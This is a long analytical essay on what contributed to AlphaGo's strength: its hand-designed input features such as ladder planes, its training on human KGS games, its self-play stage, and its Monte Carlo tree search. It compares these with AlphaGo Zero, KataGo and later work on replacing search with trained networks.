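The 2017 word is better for the question of generality. All 35 calculated planes are domain knowledge, since chess pieces don't have liberties and a chess program has no use for a ladder search. Because AlphaGo relies on these planes, it also falls short of the raw-input standard that Hassabis set at Oxford.

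AlphaGo Zero's network received 17 input planes, which encoded the positions of both players' stones over the last eight turns and the colour to play. When DeepMind's team trained a network of this design on the same human games used to train AlphaGo Fan's policy network, it predicted 60.4% of human moves. The 2016 design with 256 filters and all 48 planes predicted 55.9%. The newer network had about 40 layers instead of 13, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the features. But the better network design evidently raised accuracy by much more than working from raw positions lowered it.

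### Ladders as a test case

Ladders can be hard for a network to learn without hand-designed features, though human beginners understand them after a few examples. AlphaGo Zero learned about openings, territory, and the life and death of groups from self-play, but Silver and colleagues were surprised that it understood ladders only much later in its training.

Researchers at Facebook studied this more closely in *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), using their own version of AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero. Their program learned from about 20 million games of self-play without any ladder feature. They collected 100 ladder positions and measured how often the program made a mistake in them at different stages of training.

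Its ladder play improved overall but fluctuated widely, and worsened temporarily each time the team reduced the size of the training steps. It still made mistakes late in training. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations per move reduced the mistakes but did not eliminate them. Tian and colleagues conclude that the program "never fully mastered" ladders. They suspect that convolutional networks are badly suited to ladders and memorise particular cases instead of learning the general procedure.

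ELF OpenGo's network had 20 blocks with two layers of 3 by 3 filters in each, so information could travel about 40 lines, more than twice the width of the board. That was far enough for the network to take the deciding stone into account. Part of the difficulty was learning that a stone across a wide empty space mattered, and that a small shift in its position could change the result.

Simple ladders are within a network's ability. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, an analysis from 2023, examined Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero that also has no ladder inputs. The researchers made 50 pairs of positions that differed only in whether one of the defender's stones stood in the ladder's path. Without that stone, the raw network gave the move that continued the ladder an average probability of 39.7%. With it, the probability fell to 3.4%. (These averages are on a logarithmic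 scale.)

Each layer of the network produces 256 grids of numbers, called channels. The researchers copied the values of a single channel in the first five blocks from the position with the blocking stone into the network's calculation for the position without it. This alone produced 80% of the change in the network's judgement of the move. The network had therefore learned something close to a ladder feature of its own. It had learned this separately for each of the four directions in which a ladder can run, whereas a programmed ladder search needs only one procedure.

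These results fit together if networks learn ladders as a collection of shortcuts that work in simple and common cases but fail in some others. Liberty counting may be similar. A comment on the Leela Zero analysis describes positions in which that program couldn't detect that a large group was in atari, even though counting liberties is a basic part of the game.

A tree search can correct some of these errors by playing the ladder out. But a ladder can last for dozens of moves, and the search may have to read the same ladder again in each branch. A ladder plane gives the result immediately in every new position. The plane could also mislead the program in rare cases, because a chase that captures nothing may still be worth playing if its moves threaten another group. If the plane shows that the ladder fails, the policy network may give the move such a low prior that the search hardly examines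 it.

ELF OpenGo played at a superhuman level despite its weakness with ladders. An early version won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. In some of these games, its estimated chance of winning dropped suddenly, which Tian and colleagues link to weaknesses such as ladders, but the professionals could not keep the advantage.

### Do features add strength or save computation?

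Because the calculated planes add no new information, they should mainly save computation, and their advantage should shrink with enough layers, training and search.

In AlphaGo's tests, a small network with 128 filters and all 48 input planes predicted 54.6% of human moves, almost the same as the 54.7% for a 192-filter network with only the 12 raw planes. But the small network took 2.8 milliseconds per position instead of 4.8, which left time for more search. In games against a version of AlphaGo using the standard 48-plane network, the version using the small network won 53% and the one using the larger 12-plane network won 34%. The timings probably leave out the time needed to calculate the planes, since networks took as long per position with 4 planes as with 48.

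The best test in a self-play program comes from KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu. It starts from random play and uses no human games, but it has some Go-specific inputs. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, lists 18 planes, and nine of them contain calculated facts about Go:

- Three mark stones with one, two or three liberties.
- Four concern ladders, including which stones an opponent could capture in one now and in the two previous positions.
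- Two mark areas that are safe for one player even if the opponent could make any number of moves in a row.

KataGo also receives a number based on the komi and the size of the board, which Wu counts as another game-specific feature.

Wu trained one version without these features for about two days and compared it with the full program. The version without them reached a rating of 1,168 and the full program 1,329, a gap at which the full program would win about 72% of games between them. The version without the features had needed 1.55 times as much training to reach its rating. It also lacked two small programmed rules about passing at the end of the game, so the features may account for slightly less than the whole difference.

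That saving is useful, but it is a small part of KataGo's total improvement. Wu estimates that the changes he tested together made training about nine times as efficient, with a factor of about 3.6 coming from the four that don't depend on Go and about 2.6 from the two that do. The larger of the two Go-specific changes trained the network to predict the final score and who would own each point, rather than adding an input. This gave the network more to learn from than the result of the game alone. Wu concludes that AlphaZero's success without game-specific features is "far from obsoleting them".

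Two days of training is too short to tell whether the gap would eventually close, and neither Wu nor DeepMind's team trained two otherwise identical programs to their limit, one with the features and one without. The shortened runs did reach roughly the level of human professionals, so the features were still helping well after the program had learned the basics. The ladder tests suggest that some advantage might remain even after full training, at least in positions where long ladders matter.

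KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program in 2023, still used hand-designed features six years after AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength without them. According to *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, it received liberty counts as inputs and relied on a separate program to work out ladders.

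## How much did the human games contribute?

AlphaGo started from human games. Two of its policies were trained directly on them, and the networks that learned from self-play built on one that had first learned from human games. DeepMind's team published no test of the 2016 system without human games, so we can't measure their contribution in Elo points as we can for the feature planes. The closest evidence is from 2017, when a network that learned only from self-play took less than a day to overtake one of the same design that had learned from human games. Human games gave that later system only an early advantage, but it is less clear that AlphaGo Fan could have done without them, because DeepMind's first attempts at pure self-play were unstable.

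### The games

Most of the human moves came from KGS, an online Go server. DeepMind's team collected 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games and kept the first million for testing. Over three weeks, the policy network was trained on each of the other 28.4 million positions about 190 times, or about 24 times in each of the board's eight rotations and reflections. The rollout policy was trained on 8 million positions from another server, Tygem.

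AlphaGo began by imitating strong amateurs. Silver and colleagues give the ranks of the KGS players as 6 to 9 dan. These ranks are on the server's own amateur scale, where a 9 dan is not the same as a ninth-dan professional like Lee Sedol. Igami (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation*, describes the players as professionals, but the AlphaGo Zero paper labels the same data "amateur games".

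The players may have been more mixed than "6 to 9 dan" suggests. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) describes a KGS collection with the same number of games and positions as AlphaGo's, but says that the players were "of varying rank" and that lower dan players had played more of the games. In AlphaGo's data, 35.4% of the games were handicap games, which also suggests that many of the opponents were unequal in strength.

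Maddison and colleagues found that their network's strength depended on which players it imitated. They gave it an extra input for the rank of the player whose move it was predicting, then set that rank themselves when it played. It won 49% of its games against a fixed opponent with the rank set to 1 dan, and 68% with it set to 9 dan. That is a gain of about 135 Elo points from the same network and training games, though the margin of error is wide. AlphaGo's 48 input planes did not include the player's rank, so its policy network learned to imitate the mix of players in its training games.

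Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, found little difference between training on professional games and training on KGS games. A network trained on 81,000 professional games won 14% of its games against Fuego, an open-source program with tree search. Another network of the same design, trained on 86,000 KGS games, won 12%. Each network played 200 games against Fuego, so the difference could easily be chance.

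### Where human moves entered the system

| Component | Direct use of human moves | Indirect use |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised policy network | 28.4 million KGS positions | None |
| Rollout policy | 8 million Tygem positions | None |
| Reinforcement-learning policy network | None | Started with the supervised network's weights |
| Value network | None | Learned from games that the two policy networks played |

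The value network depended on human games even though all 30 million of its training positions came from self-play. The supervised network played every move leading up to each position, except for a single random one, so the value network learned to judge the kinds of position that arise when players move like KGS amateurs.

Human games probably influenced AlphaGo Lee's value network in much the same way. That network was trained on games produced by search, and the search presumably still took its priors from a network trained on human moves.

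### Predicting moves and playing well

Researchers had tried to predict expert moves for more than a decade before AlphaGo. Clark and Storkey review these attempts, which predicted between 25% and 41% of moves correctly, mostly by matching patterns of stones and other hand-built features. None of the resulting programs played well. Some lost to GNU Go, an older program that doesn't use Monte Carlo tree search, and developers reported that others were weak.

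In December 2014, Clark and Storkey's deep network predicted 44.4% of the moves in KGS games and beat GNU Go in 86% of games without any lookahead. Maddison and colleagues reported a 12-layer network that month that predicted 55.2% of moves and beat GNU Go in 97% of games.

Silver and colleagues compare AlphaGo's 57.0% with 44.4%, which they give as the best result from another research group. The comparison makes AlphaGo's progress in imitation look larger than it was, for two reasons. First, Clark and Storkey left out the recent moves so that their network would base its predictions on the position itself rather than on where experts had just played. In AlphaGo's own tests, leaving out the recent moves lowered accuracy by 7.1 percentage points. Second, the comparison excludes the 55.2% network, because all four of its creators went on to co-author the AlphaGo paper. The network that played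 Fan Hui ten months later was only slightly more accurate, at 55.4%.

Better prediction generally meant better play. Among the networks that Maddison and colleagues tested, one that predicted 48.0% of moves won 62% of its games against GNU Go, while one that predicted 55.2% won 97%. But accuracy is a poor guide to how a network's playing strength compares with a person's. Aja Huang, a co-author and 6 dan amateur, predicted about 52% of the moves in a sample of positions, so the best network was at least roughly his equal at prediction. Yet it was a far weaker player, winning only 11% of its games against Pachi when Pachi ran 100,000 rollouts per move, a setting at which Pachi ranked as a 2 dan amateur.

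Clark and Storkey suggest two reasons why a good predictor of expert moves might play badly. It can match the expert half the time and still lose if its other moves are terrible. It can also reach positions that rarely come up between experts, especially after its own mistakes, and its training includes few examples of how to play them. Maddison and colleagues saw that their network sometimes played as if it had misjudged whether a large group was alive or dead, an error that can lose the game.

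### What self-play added

Self-play trains a network on the positions its own moves lead to, and penalizes it for blunders that lose the game. The reinforcement-learning network won more than 80% of its games against the supervised network, which corresponds to a gain of at least 240 Elo points.

That score doesn't fit well with the network's 85% against Pachi if AlphaGo's supervised network was about as strong as the one from 2014. The 85% puts the reinforcement-learning network about 300 Elo points above Pachi, and a score of 11% puts the 2014 network about 360 points below. With a gap of 660 points, the stronger network should win 98% of the games between them. Either AlphaGo's supervised network was considerably better than the 2014 network, or self-play helped more against a program with search than against another raw network. DeepMind's team did not publish the supervised network's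 score against Pachi, which would show which explanation is right.

The way the networks chose their moves may also have affected the result. In these tests, the reinforcement-learning network picked each move at random according to its probabilities, and the supervised network presumably did the same. A network that imitates people spreads its probability over several moves, so it often plays its second or third choice, including typical human mistakes. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from concentrating probability on moves that the network already rated most likely.

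### Why the weaker policy worked better in the search

Silver and colleagues also use that concentration to explain why AlphaGo's search worked better with the supervised network, since the search needs several good candidate moves to compare.

A network trained only to imitate human games can narrow about 250 legal moves to a short list that almost always contains a strong player's choice. Maddison and colleagues found that the expert's move was among their network's ten most probable moves in 94% of positions.

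Silver and colleagues only presume that this explanation is right and report no experiment that tests it. AlphaGo already used a constant, the softmax temperature, to control how concentrated the priors were. The team could have adjusted it to spread out the reinforcement-learning network's probabilities and then compared the two networks again, but they don't say whether they did.

Even if the explanation is right, it applies to REINFORCE and not to self-play in general. REINFORCE rewards only winning, so if one good move wins slightly more often than another, training can keep raising the first move's probability and lowering the second's. AlphaGo Zero's network learned to match the share of visits its search gave each move, and it supplied good priors without any human games.

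### Learning to judge positions

At first, human games seemed nearly useless for training the value network, because it memorised their results. The 28.4 million training positions shared only about 160,000 results, or one for every 180 or so positions. A network with millions of weights can reduce its training error by identifying the game a position comes from and outputting that game's result. Training instead on self-play games, with only one position taken from each, prevented this.

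The human results had other drawbacks. A game between amateurs shows who would win from a position if amateurs played it out, but AlphaGo needed to predict who would win between much stronger players. The handicap games were also a problem because players normally drop komi in them. White could lose such a game by three points but would have won it with AlphaGo's komi of 7.5.

Still, a network could learn from the KGS results without memorising them. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues trained a single network to predict both the human's move and the winner. They gave errors about the winner a hundredth of their normal weight, so the shared layers learned mostly from the moves, which differ from position to position. The error in predicting the winner was 0.177 on the training positions and 0.185 on new ones.

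These figures may not be on the same scale as the 0.19 and 0.37 that the team reported for the KGS games in 2016, because the team divided the 2017 errors by four and doesn't state whether it did so in 2016. But the gap between the errors on training positions and new ones was very small in 2017, and dividing by four would not hide a gap as large as the one in 2016. The earlier failure therefore came partly from training a separate value network on so few games, and self-play was one of at least two ways to fix it.

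### Two networks of the same design

DeepMind's most direct test of how much human games contributed compared two networks. One was the network that learned to predict both moves and winners from human games. The other was AlphaGo Zero's network after three days of self-play from a random start. Both had 20 blocks of layers and took the same raw inputs. The team combined each network with search and gave the resulting players about 0.4 seconds per move.

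The human-trained player was stronger at first. The self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours, and continued to improve. The team also tested both networks, without search, on a separate collection of professional games:

| Test on professional games | Human-trained network | Self-taught network |
|---|---|---|
| Moves predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 |

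The self-taught network had the lower error, so it predicted the winners of games between professionals more accurately, although it had never trained on a human game. In the main text of the preprint, Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was better at this, which contradicts the figures in their table.

"Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" suggests that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". The first row of the table supports this only modestly. The self-taught network chose the professional's exact move in almost half of positions, only about five percentage points less often than the network trained on human moves. A larger version reached 51.3% after 40 days of training. Much of what AlphaGo Fan learned from people was evidently knowledge about Go that a program can also discover by playing, and a smaller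 part was specific to human habits.

Self-play took more computation than the 24-hour figure suggests. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, so at a steady rate it played about 1.6 million in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as in the KGS collection. If each game lasted about 200 moves, at 0.4 seconds per move, that is about four years of thinking time, which DeepMind fitted into a day by running many games at once. The human-trained network needed none of this computation because KGS players had already produced the games. For a team with less computing power, the head start from human games would have lasted much longer.

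The experiment also compares a network trained only on human games with one trained only by self-play, whereas AlphaGo Fan used human games first and self-play afterwards. AlphaGo Master was trained on human games and then by the newer self-play method, but it also kept the hand-designed features and rollouts, so comparing it with AlphaGo Zero doesn't isolate the effect of the human games either.

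### Could the 2016 program have started from random play?

The morning after AlphaGo's first win against Lee Sedol, Hassabis told Byford in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future* that DeepMind would try training from self-play alone in the next few months. He expected this to take longer, perhaps a few months of training, because the program would begin with random moves. He also said that DeepMind "could have done that before" and that it would not have made AlphaGo stronger, but the team had not yet tested this.

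In a question session on Reddit in October 2017, David Silver, the first author of both AlphaGo papers, said that DeepMind's initial attempts to learn entirely from self-play "were quite unstable" and that the team tried many experiments before arriving at AlphaGo Zero's method. He did not say when those attempts took place or whether they used the networks and training rules of 2016. Still, his account makes it unlikely that the team could have skipped the first stage and left everything else unchanged.

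Igami treats the human-trained weights as the starting value in a numerical search for a better policy. REINFORCE with a deep network is not guaranteed to reach the same policy from every starting value, so a worse start could lead to a worse policy and not just a longer search. There are two reasons to think that the starting value mattered for AlphaGo.

A human game gives the network more to learn from than a self-play game does. It supplies a move to imitate in every position, which Silver and colleagues say in the 2016 paper makes for fast learning with "immediate feedback". A self-play game supplies one result for perhaps 200 moves. Hassabis made the same point to Byford when he compared Go with Atari games, in which most actions change the score, so it is quickly clear which ones helped. When both players move almost at random, the result depends on hundreds of mistakes by each side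 and reveals very little about any one move. The reinforcement-learning stage used only 1.28 million games, which was enough to improve a network that already played competently but may have been far too few to train one from scratch.

The other is forgetting. Silver explained on Reddit that methods which improve a policy by small steps, such as REINFORCE, can lose earlier improvements. Thomas Anthony, a researcher who had worked on a method similar to AlphaGo Zero's, added that a network without lookahead may learn to exploit a weakness in its opponent instead of learning to play well. AlphaGo's pool of past opponents reduced this risk but may not have removed it. In the same discussion, a programmer who had followed the 2016 paper to build a gomoku (five-in-a-row) program, starting from a network trained on strong players' games, reported that self-play improved the program at first but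 then seemed to make it forget what it had learned. One amateur project is weak evidence, but it suggests that the procedure could fail even with a good start.

Older programs had already learned Go from self-play without human games. The AlphaGo Zero paper mentions two, NeuroGo and RLGO, which reached only a weak amateur level. They had much smaller networks or none, so we can't infer from them how well AlphaGo's larger networks would have done without human games.

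AlphaGo Zero overcame the shortage of information by running a search at every move of its self-play games and training the network to match the moves the search selected. This gave the network a target move for every position, as the KGS games had done for AlphaGo Fan's network, and the targets improved as the network did.

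## How much did the tree search contribute, and is it specific to Go?

Tree search raised AlphaGo's networks from the level of a good amateur to that of a professional. In DeepMind's tests, the policy network had a rating of 1,517 when it played without search, and the full program on a single machine had 2,890. But the search depended just as much on the networks, and without them it was weaker than Go programs already on sale. Monte Carlo tree search contains no knowledge of Go and works in many other fields, but it needs an exact way to calculate what each move leads to. AlphaGo's developers programmed both that calculation and the search itself.

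### How Go programs came to use it

Traditional chess programs use minimax search, which assumes that each player picks the best move available, and score the positions where the search stops. This method also worked for checkers and Othello, but it failed in Go because nobody had a good enough scoring function.

Rollouts offered a way around the problem, since anyone can score a finished game. In *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, Tesauro and Galperin (1996) tested them in backgammon. They took three simple networks that played badly and had each one choose the move that did best in simulated games. The opponent was TD-Gammon, a leading backgammon program, set to play without lookahead. Without simulations, two of the networks lost heavily to TD-Gammon, but with simulations both played about as well as it did. The third network was better to begin with, and with simulations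 it clearly beat TD-Gammon.

By 2003, Go programs were using rollouts but reached only a weak amateur level. A plain average of rollouts overrates a move that loses to one precise reply and wins against all the others, because most rollouts miss that reply.

Two papers from 2006 fixed this by adding a tree. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, described a search that stores the results of its rollouts in a growing tree and directs later ones towards the moves that have done well. The opponent's strong replies then get most of the visits, and the average comes to reflect them. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári supplied a rule for choosing which move to try next:

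a = argmax (Q(s, a) + c × √(ln N(s) / N(s, a)))

Q is a move's average result, N(s) is the number of visits to the position and N(s, a) is the number of visits to the move. The rule comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide coins between testing machines and playing the best one so far. With enough simulations, a search that uses this rule converges on perfect play. AlphaGo's rule has the same two parts, but its bonus also depends on the prior from the policy network.

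Programs using Monte Carlo tree search soon overtook older Go programs. Notes from the University of Alberta list the winners of the Computer Olympiad, a yearly tournament for game programs. In 2006, the older program GNU Go still won on the full-sized board, while Crazy Stone won on the 9 by 9 board. A year later, MoGo and Crazy Stone, which both used tree search, finished ahead of GNU Go on the full board. In DeepMind's tournament, GNU Go was rated 431 and Crazy Stone 1,929.

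Tree search was not the only cause of that difference. Silver and colleagues write that the earlier tree-search programs used "substantial domain expertise", in the form of handcrafted patterns that guided the rollouts and the choice of moves in the tree. By 2015 Crazy Stone and Zen had reached 6 dan on the KGS server's amateur scale. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), progress had by then stalled below professional strength.

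### Removing one part at a time

DeepMind's team measured how much each part contributed by running a tournament between seven versions of AlphaGo. Each version had 5 seconds per move on one machine.

| Version | Elo rating | Below the full program |
|---|---|---|
| Full program | 2,890 | – |
| Without the value network | 2,416 | 474 |
| Without rollouts | 2,177 | 713 |
| Without the policy network | 2,077 | 813 |
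| Search with the value network only | 1,655 | 1,235 |
| Policy network without search | 1,517 | 1,373 |
| Search without either network | 1,457 | 1,433 |

A gap of 1,373 points means the policy network alone would win about one game in 2,700 against the full program. Silver and colleagues equate one amateur rank on KGS with roughly 230 points, so the gap is about six ranks. The full program on one machine was about as strong as Fan Hui, and every reduced version was much weaker than him.

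This test used the policy network trained on human games. The reinforcement-learning network was at least 240 points stronger, and a set of *AlphaGo tutorial slides* rates it at about 3 dan amateur. Measured from that network, the gain from search shrinks to about 1,130 points.

Both figures combine the effect of looking ahead with the effect of evaluating positions, because the policy network played without the value network or rollouts. A program could use the value network without a tree by choosing the legal move that leads to the position with the highest estimated value. The tournament didn't include such a program, so we can't separate the two effects.

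Without the networks, AlphaGo's search was rated 472 points below Crazy Stone and won only 5% of their games, as the last row of the table shows. Even this version had some help from human play, since its rollouts and priors came from pattern-based policies. Crazy Stone and Zen evidently had better traditional searches, and AlphaGo's advantage over them came from its networks. The policy network alone, without search, beat the search without networks in 78% of their games.

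These losses can't be turned into percentages because they don't add up. The losses from the three single removals total 2,000 points, which is more than the 1,433 points between the full program and the search without either network. The program loses 474 and 813 points when the two networks are removed separately, or 1,287 in total, but 1,433 when they are removed together.

The value of each part depends on which others are present:

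| Part added to the search | Already in the search | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network | Value network | 522 |
| Policy network | Value network and rollouts | 813 |
| Policy network | Rollouts | 959 |
| Value network | Policy network and rollouts | 474 |
| Value network | Rollouts | 620 |
| Rollouts | Value network | 422 |
| Rollouts | Policy network and value network | 713 |

Adding the policy network improved a search that had only rollouts almost twice as much as it improved one that had only the value network. The share of AlphaGo's strength attributed to search or to a particular network therefore depends on an arbitrary choice about what to remove first.

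Surprisingly, removing the rollouts weakened the program more than removing the value network, even though the value network had judged positions more accurately than averages of 100 rollouts in a separate test. Silver and colleagues suggest that the two methods make up for each other's weaknesses. The hardware may also have played a part. The full program used two graphics processors for the policy network and six for the value network. When the team removed the value network, they gave all eight to the policy network, which made up for some of the loss. When they removed the rollouts, they could not run the networks on the ordinary processors this freed.

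### Smaller gaps against other programs

Most of the ratings in the table depend heavily on games between versions of AlphaGo, and such games tend to exaggerate differences in strength. DeepMind's published win rates against other programs provide a check on the size of this exaggeration.

The full program won 494 of its 495 even games against other companies' and researchers' programs, which shows that it was much stronger but not by how much. The games in which Crazy Stone and Zen received four handicap stones are more informative. The full program won 77% of these games against Crazy Stone, and the version without the value network won 53%. The Elo formula turns those scores into +210 and +21 points relative to Crazy Stone, a difference of about 190. The same calculation for the other versions gives these losses:

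| Part removed | Loss in overall rating | Loss against Crazy Stone | Loss against Zen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network | 474 | 190 | 190 |
| Rollouts | 713 | 560 | 510 |
| Policy network | 813 | 510 | 630 |

All the losses are smaller against these opponents, and the loss from removing the value network falls by more than half. The handicap may explain some of this, because the value network learned from even games and may have been less reliable when the opponent started with four extra stones. The figures also have wide margins of error. The 77% against Crazy Stone, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from 69% to 84%.

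The ratings are least reliable for the policy network without search. Its rating predicts that it would win 78% of its games against the open-source program Pachi, but it won 55%. The rating predicts that it would win 11% against Zen, but it won every game. The confidence interval for that result is so wide that the two programs probably played only about nine games, but nine wins in a row would still be almost impossible if the rating were right. Crazy Stone was only slightly stronger than Zen and lost 8% of its games to the same network. Either Zen had a weakness that this network exploited, or the published table contains an error.

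The 2014 imitation network won 11% of its games against Pachi, while AlphaGo's reinforcement-learning network won 85%. Most of that rise came from better imitation rather than self-play, since AlphaGo's supervised network already won 55% against Pachi running four times as many simulations.

Games against Pachi give a second estimate of what the search added. When Pachi had four handicap stones, the full program won 99% of the games and the policy network alone won 35%. That is a difference of about 900 rating points, compared with 1,373 in the overall ratings. The full program lost so few games that the true difference could be a few hundred points lower or much higher, but even the lower figure would be a large contribution.

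### More processors, more search

DeepMind's team also varied the hardware while keeping all of AlphaGo's parts and allowing 2 seconds per move. This tests the effect of search more cleanly, because only the amount of computation changed.

| Search threads | Ordinary processors | Graphics processors | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 8 | 2,203 |
| 4 | 48 | 8 | 2,564 |
| 16 | 48 | 8 | 2,778 |
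| 40 | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| 40 | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| 40 | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| 40 | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| 64 | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

Even with one thread, search raised the rating 686 points above that of the policy network alone, which is half of the total gain from search. In 2 seconds at the start of a game, one thread has time for roughly 2,000 rollouts. Going from one thread to two added another 190 points, and each later doubling added less than that, with a gain of 89 points from 16 threads to 32.

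Returns diminished even more sharply for graphics processors. A second one added 557 points, but the next six together added only 152. When there was only one, the two networks had to share it, and positions may have piled up waiting for evaluation. The version that played Fan Hui had 22 times as many graphics processors as the single-machine version and was rated 250 points higher. Adding another 104 raised the rating by only 28 points, well within the margin of error.

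Across all these tests, changing only the hardware shifted AlphaGo's rating by almost 1,000 points, from the level of a strong amateur to above Fan Hui's rating. This complicates comparisons with earlier programs. Crazy Stone ran on 32 processors and Zen on 8, the best single-machine configuration each supported, and neither used graphics processors. Nobody published a test of either program on a cluster like AlphaGo's.

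Hardware can't account for the whole advance, though. With one graphics processor and 2 seconds per move, AlphaGo was rated about 250 points above Crazy Stone, which had 5 seconds. The extra processors also helped AlphaGo because its networks could use them.

### Can a better network replace the search?

If a network could learn everything a search would find, it would not need the search. AlphaGo Zero's network came much closer to this than AlphaGo Fan's. It reached a rating of 3,055 by playing the move it ranked highest, without lookahead. That was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan using its full search and 176 graphics processors.

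But search still added 2,130 points to the raw network's rating, bringing the complete AlphaGo Zero to 5,185. Search therefore added more in 2017 than in 2016, although the raw network had gained about 1,500 points. A network that judges positions more accurately also gives the search better information. According to the blog post *truth from zero* (2017), the best human players were more than 1,500 points below AlphaGo Zero. That puts them up to about 600 points above the raw network, so AlphaGo Zero would probably have lost to them without search.

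The raw network's strength also came from search, because the network had trained on the moves the search selected. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo in 2026, said in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that this kind of training moves the work of the search into the network, so the next search starts from a higher level.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search could be replaced by more training. He used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, and trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. He then tested networks from different stages of training on the 9 by 9 board, with search trees of between 1 and 512 positions. With ten times as much training computation, a network needed only about one fifteenth as much search to play equally well. This held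 down to a tree with a single position, which means no lookahead.

The result surprised Jones at first because he had expected play to need much less computation than training. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's moves in every position that might arise.

Jones's exchange rate between training and search suggests how hard it would be to remove the search from a strong Go program. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, so it could run around 20,000 in the 5 seconds it had for each move in the rating games. Replacing a search of that size would take about 4,500 times as much training at Jones's rate. AlphaGo Zero had trained for 40 days, so this would take almost 500 years on the same hardware. This is only an illustration, because full-sized Go is far larger than 9 by 9 Hex and Jones did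 not test search trees anywhere near 20,000 simulations.

Using a larger network might narrow the gap. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) studied AlphaZero's method in two small games, Connect Four and Pentago. If the pattern they found also holds for Go, AlphaGo Zero's network was much too small for the amount of training it received, and one up to a hundred times larger would have played better after the same training time. But a larger network would also have slowed the search, which gave DeepMind a reason to keep the network small.

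The best examples of strong play without search come from chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues trained a network with 270 million weights to reproduce the evaluations of Stockfish 16, a leading chess program. Playing against people on Lichess without search, the network reached a blitz rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level. It did not fully match Stockfish, and the researchers could not tell whether a larger network would.

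Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, has even stronger raw networks. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines one called BT4, which plays at grandmaster level using only its policy network. In an informal test, BT4 won all five games against a person rated above 2,100.

All of these networks learned to play with the help of search. BT4 comes from a family of networks trained through self-play with Monte Carlo tree search. Ruoss and colleagues' network copied a program that searches, so *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes their work as distilling a search algorithm into a network. These networks show that a program can do without search during play if search was used in its training.

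The evidence for Go is weaker. Jang says that even a small network of about ten layers, trained on expert games, will probably beat most people without search, but most people are far below professional level. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) presents LoGos, a language model trained on Go and general tasks, and calls its ability comparable to that of professionals. On a test of choosing moves, LoGos was more accurate than a KataGo network trained to imitate 9 dan players. But a KataGo network that imitates beginners scored 67.4% on the same test, so a player can evidently get most of the answers right and still be very weak. Only games against strong opponents could confirm that LoGos is comparable to professionals.

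### What the search needs

Silver and colleagues designed AlphaGo's search for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, both players can see the whole position, chance plays no part and the only reward comes at the end. Go, chess and checkers all meet these conditions. Tree search in general depends on some of these conditions more than others.

The most important requirement for tree search is a simulator, a program that gives the exact result of any move. For AlphaGo, the programmed rules of Go served as the simulator. A robot has no such simulator for a crowded kitchen, and an error in predicting one step can make every later step in the simulation wrong. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned its own model to use in its search. Randomness is less of an obstacle because a simulator can generate dice rolls, as the backgammon experiments show.

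A search also needs a manageable set of separate moves. Its formulas compare how often it has visited each move, and these counts are only useful if it returns to the same moves many times. Jang points out that this fails for language models, which can continue their reasoning in so many ways that they will almost never produce the same step twice. The visit counts therefore carry little information.

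Finally, the program must be able to distinguish good results from bad ones. Go has an exact final score, but the possible courses of a business negotiation, Jang's example, can't be sorted as neatly into better and worse. Jang describes how a network that no longer evaluates finished positions correctly can make the search choose worse moves than the policy network would have chosen alone.

Games with hidden information require a different kind of search. In *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), Schmid explains that perfect play in Go or chess never requires randomness, while in poker it often does. A poker player who always bluffs with the same hands becomes predictable. AlphaGo's search picks one best move for each position, so it would be predictable in the same way. Schmid and his colleagues designed a search for hidden information and used it in DeepStack, a poker program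 that beat professional players at no-limit Texas hold'em.

Many problems outside board games meet the requirements, or come close enough. The 2016 AlphaGo paper lists planning, scheduling and constraint satisfaction (finding values that obey a set of rules). Research cited in *An Efficient Algorithm for Thresholding Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) uses Monte Carlo tree search to design molecules and to find short routes through a set of cities. Researchers have also adapted it for language models, despite the difficulty Jang describes. *Holistically Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search for Intricate Information Seeking* (2025) uses it to guide information searches, and *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) combines tree search with policy-gradient learning, the family of training methods that includes REINFORCE.

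### General method or built-in knowledge?

Tree search is arguably general because its central formula treats Go moves exactly as it would treat slot machines, and has no terms for stones, liberties or territory. *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) lists as one of tree search's main advantages that it needs no handmade scoring function, the part of Deep Blue that contained the most chess knowledge. To move the search to another game, a programmer would replace the functions that list the legal moves, apply a move and score the final position. Those functions are domain knowledge, but they contain only the rules, which a human beginner also receives. The programmer would also need to replace AlphaGo's rollout patterns and its way of dividing up thinking time, although the basic method works without them.

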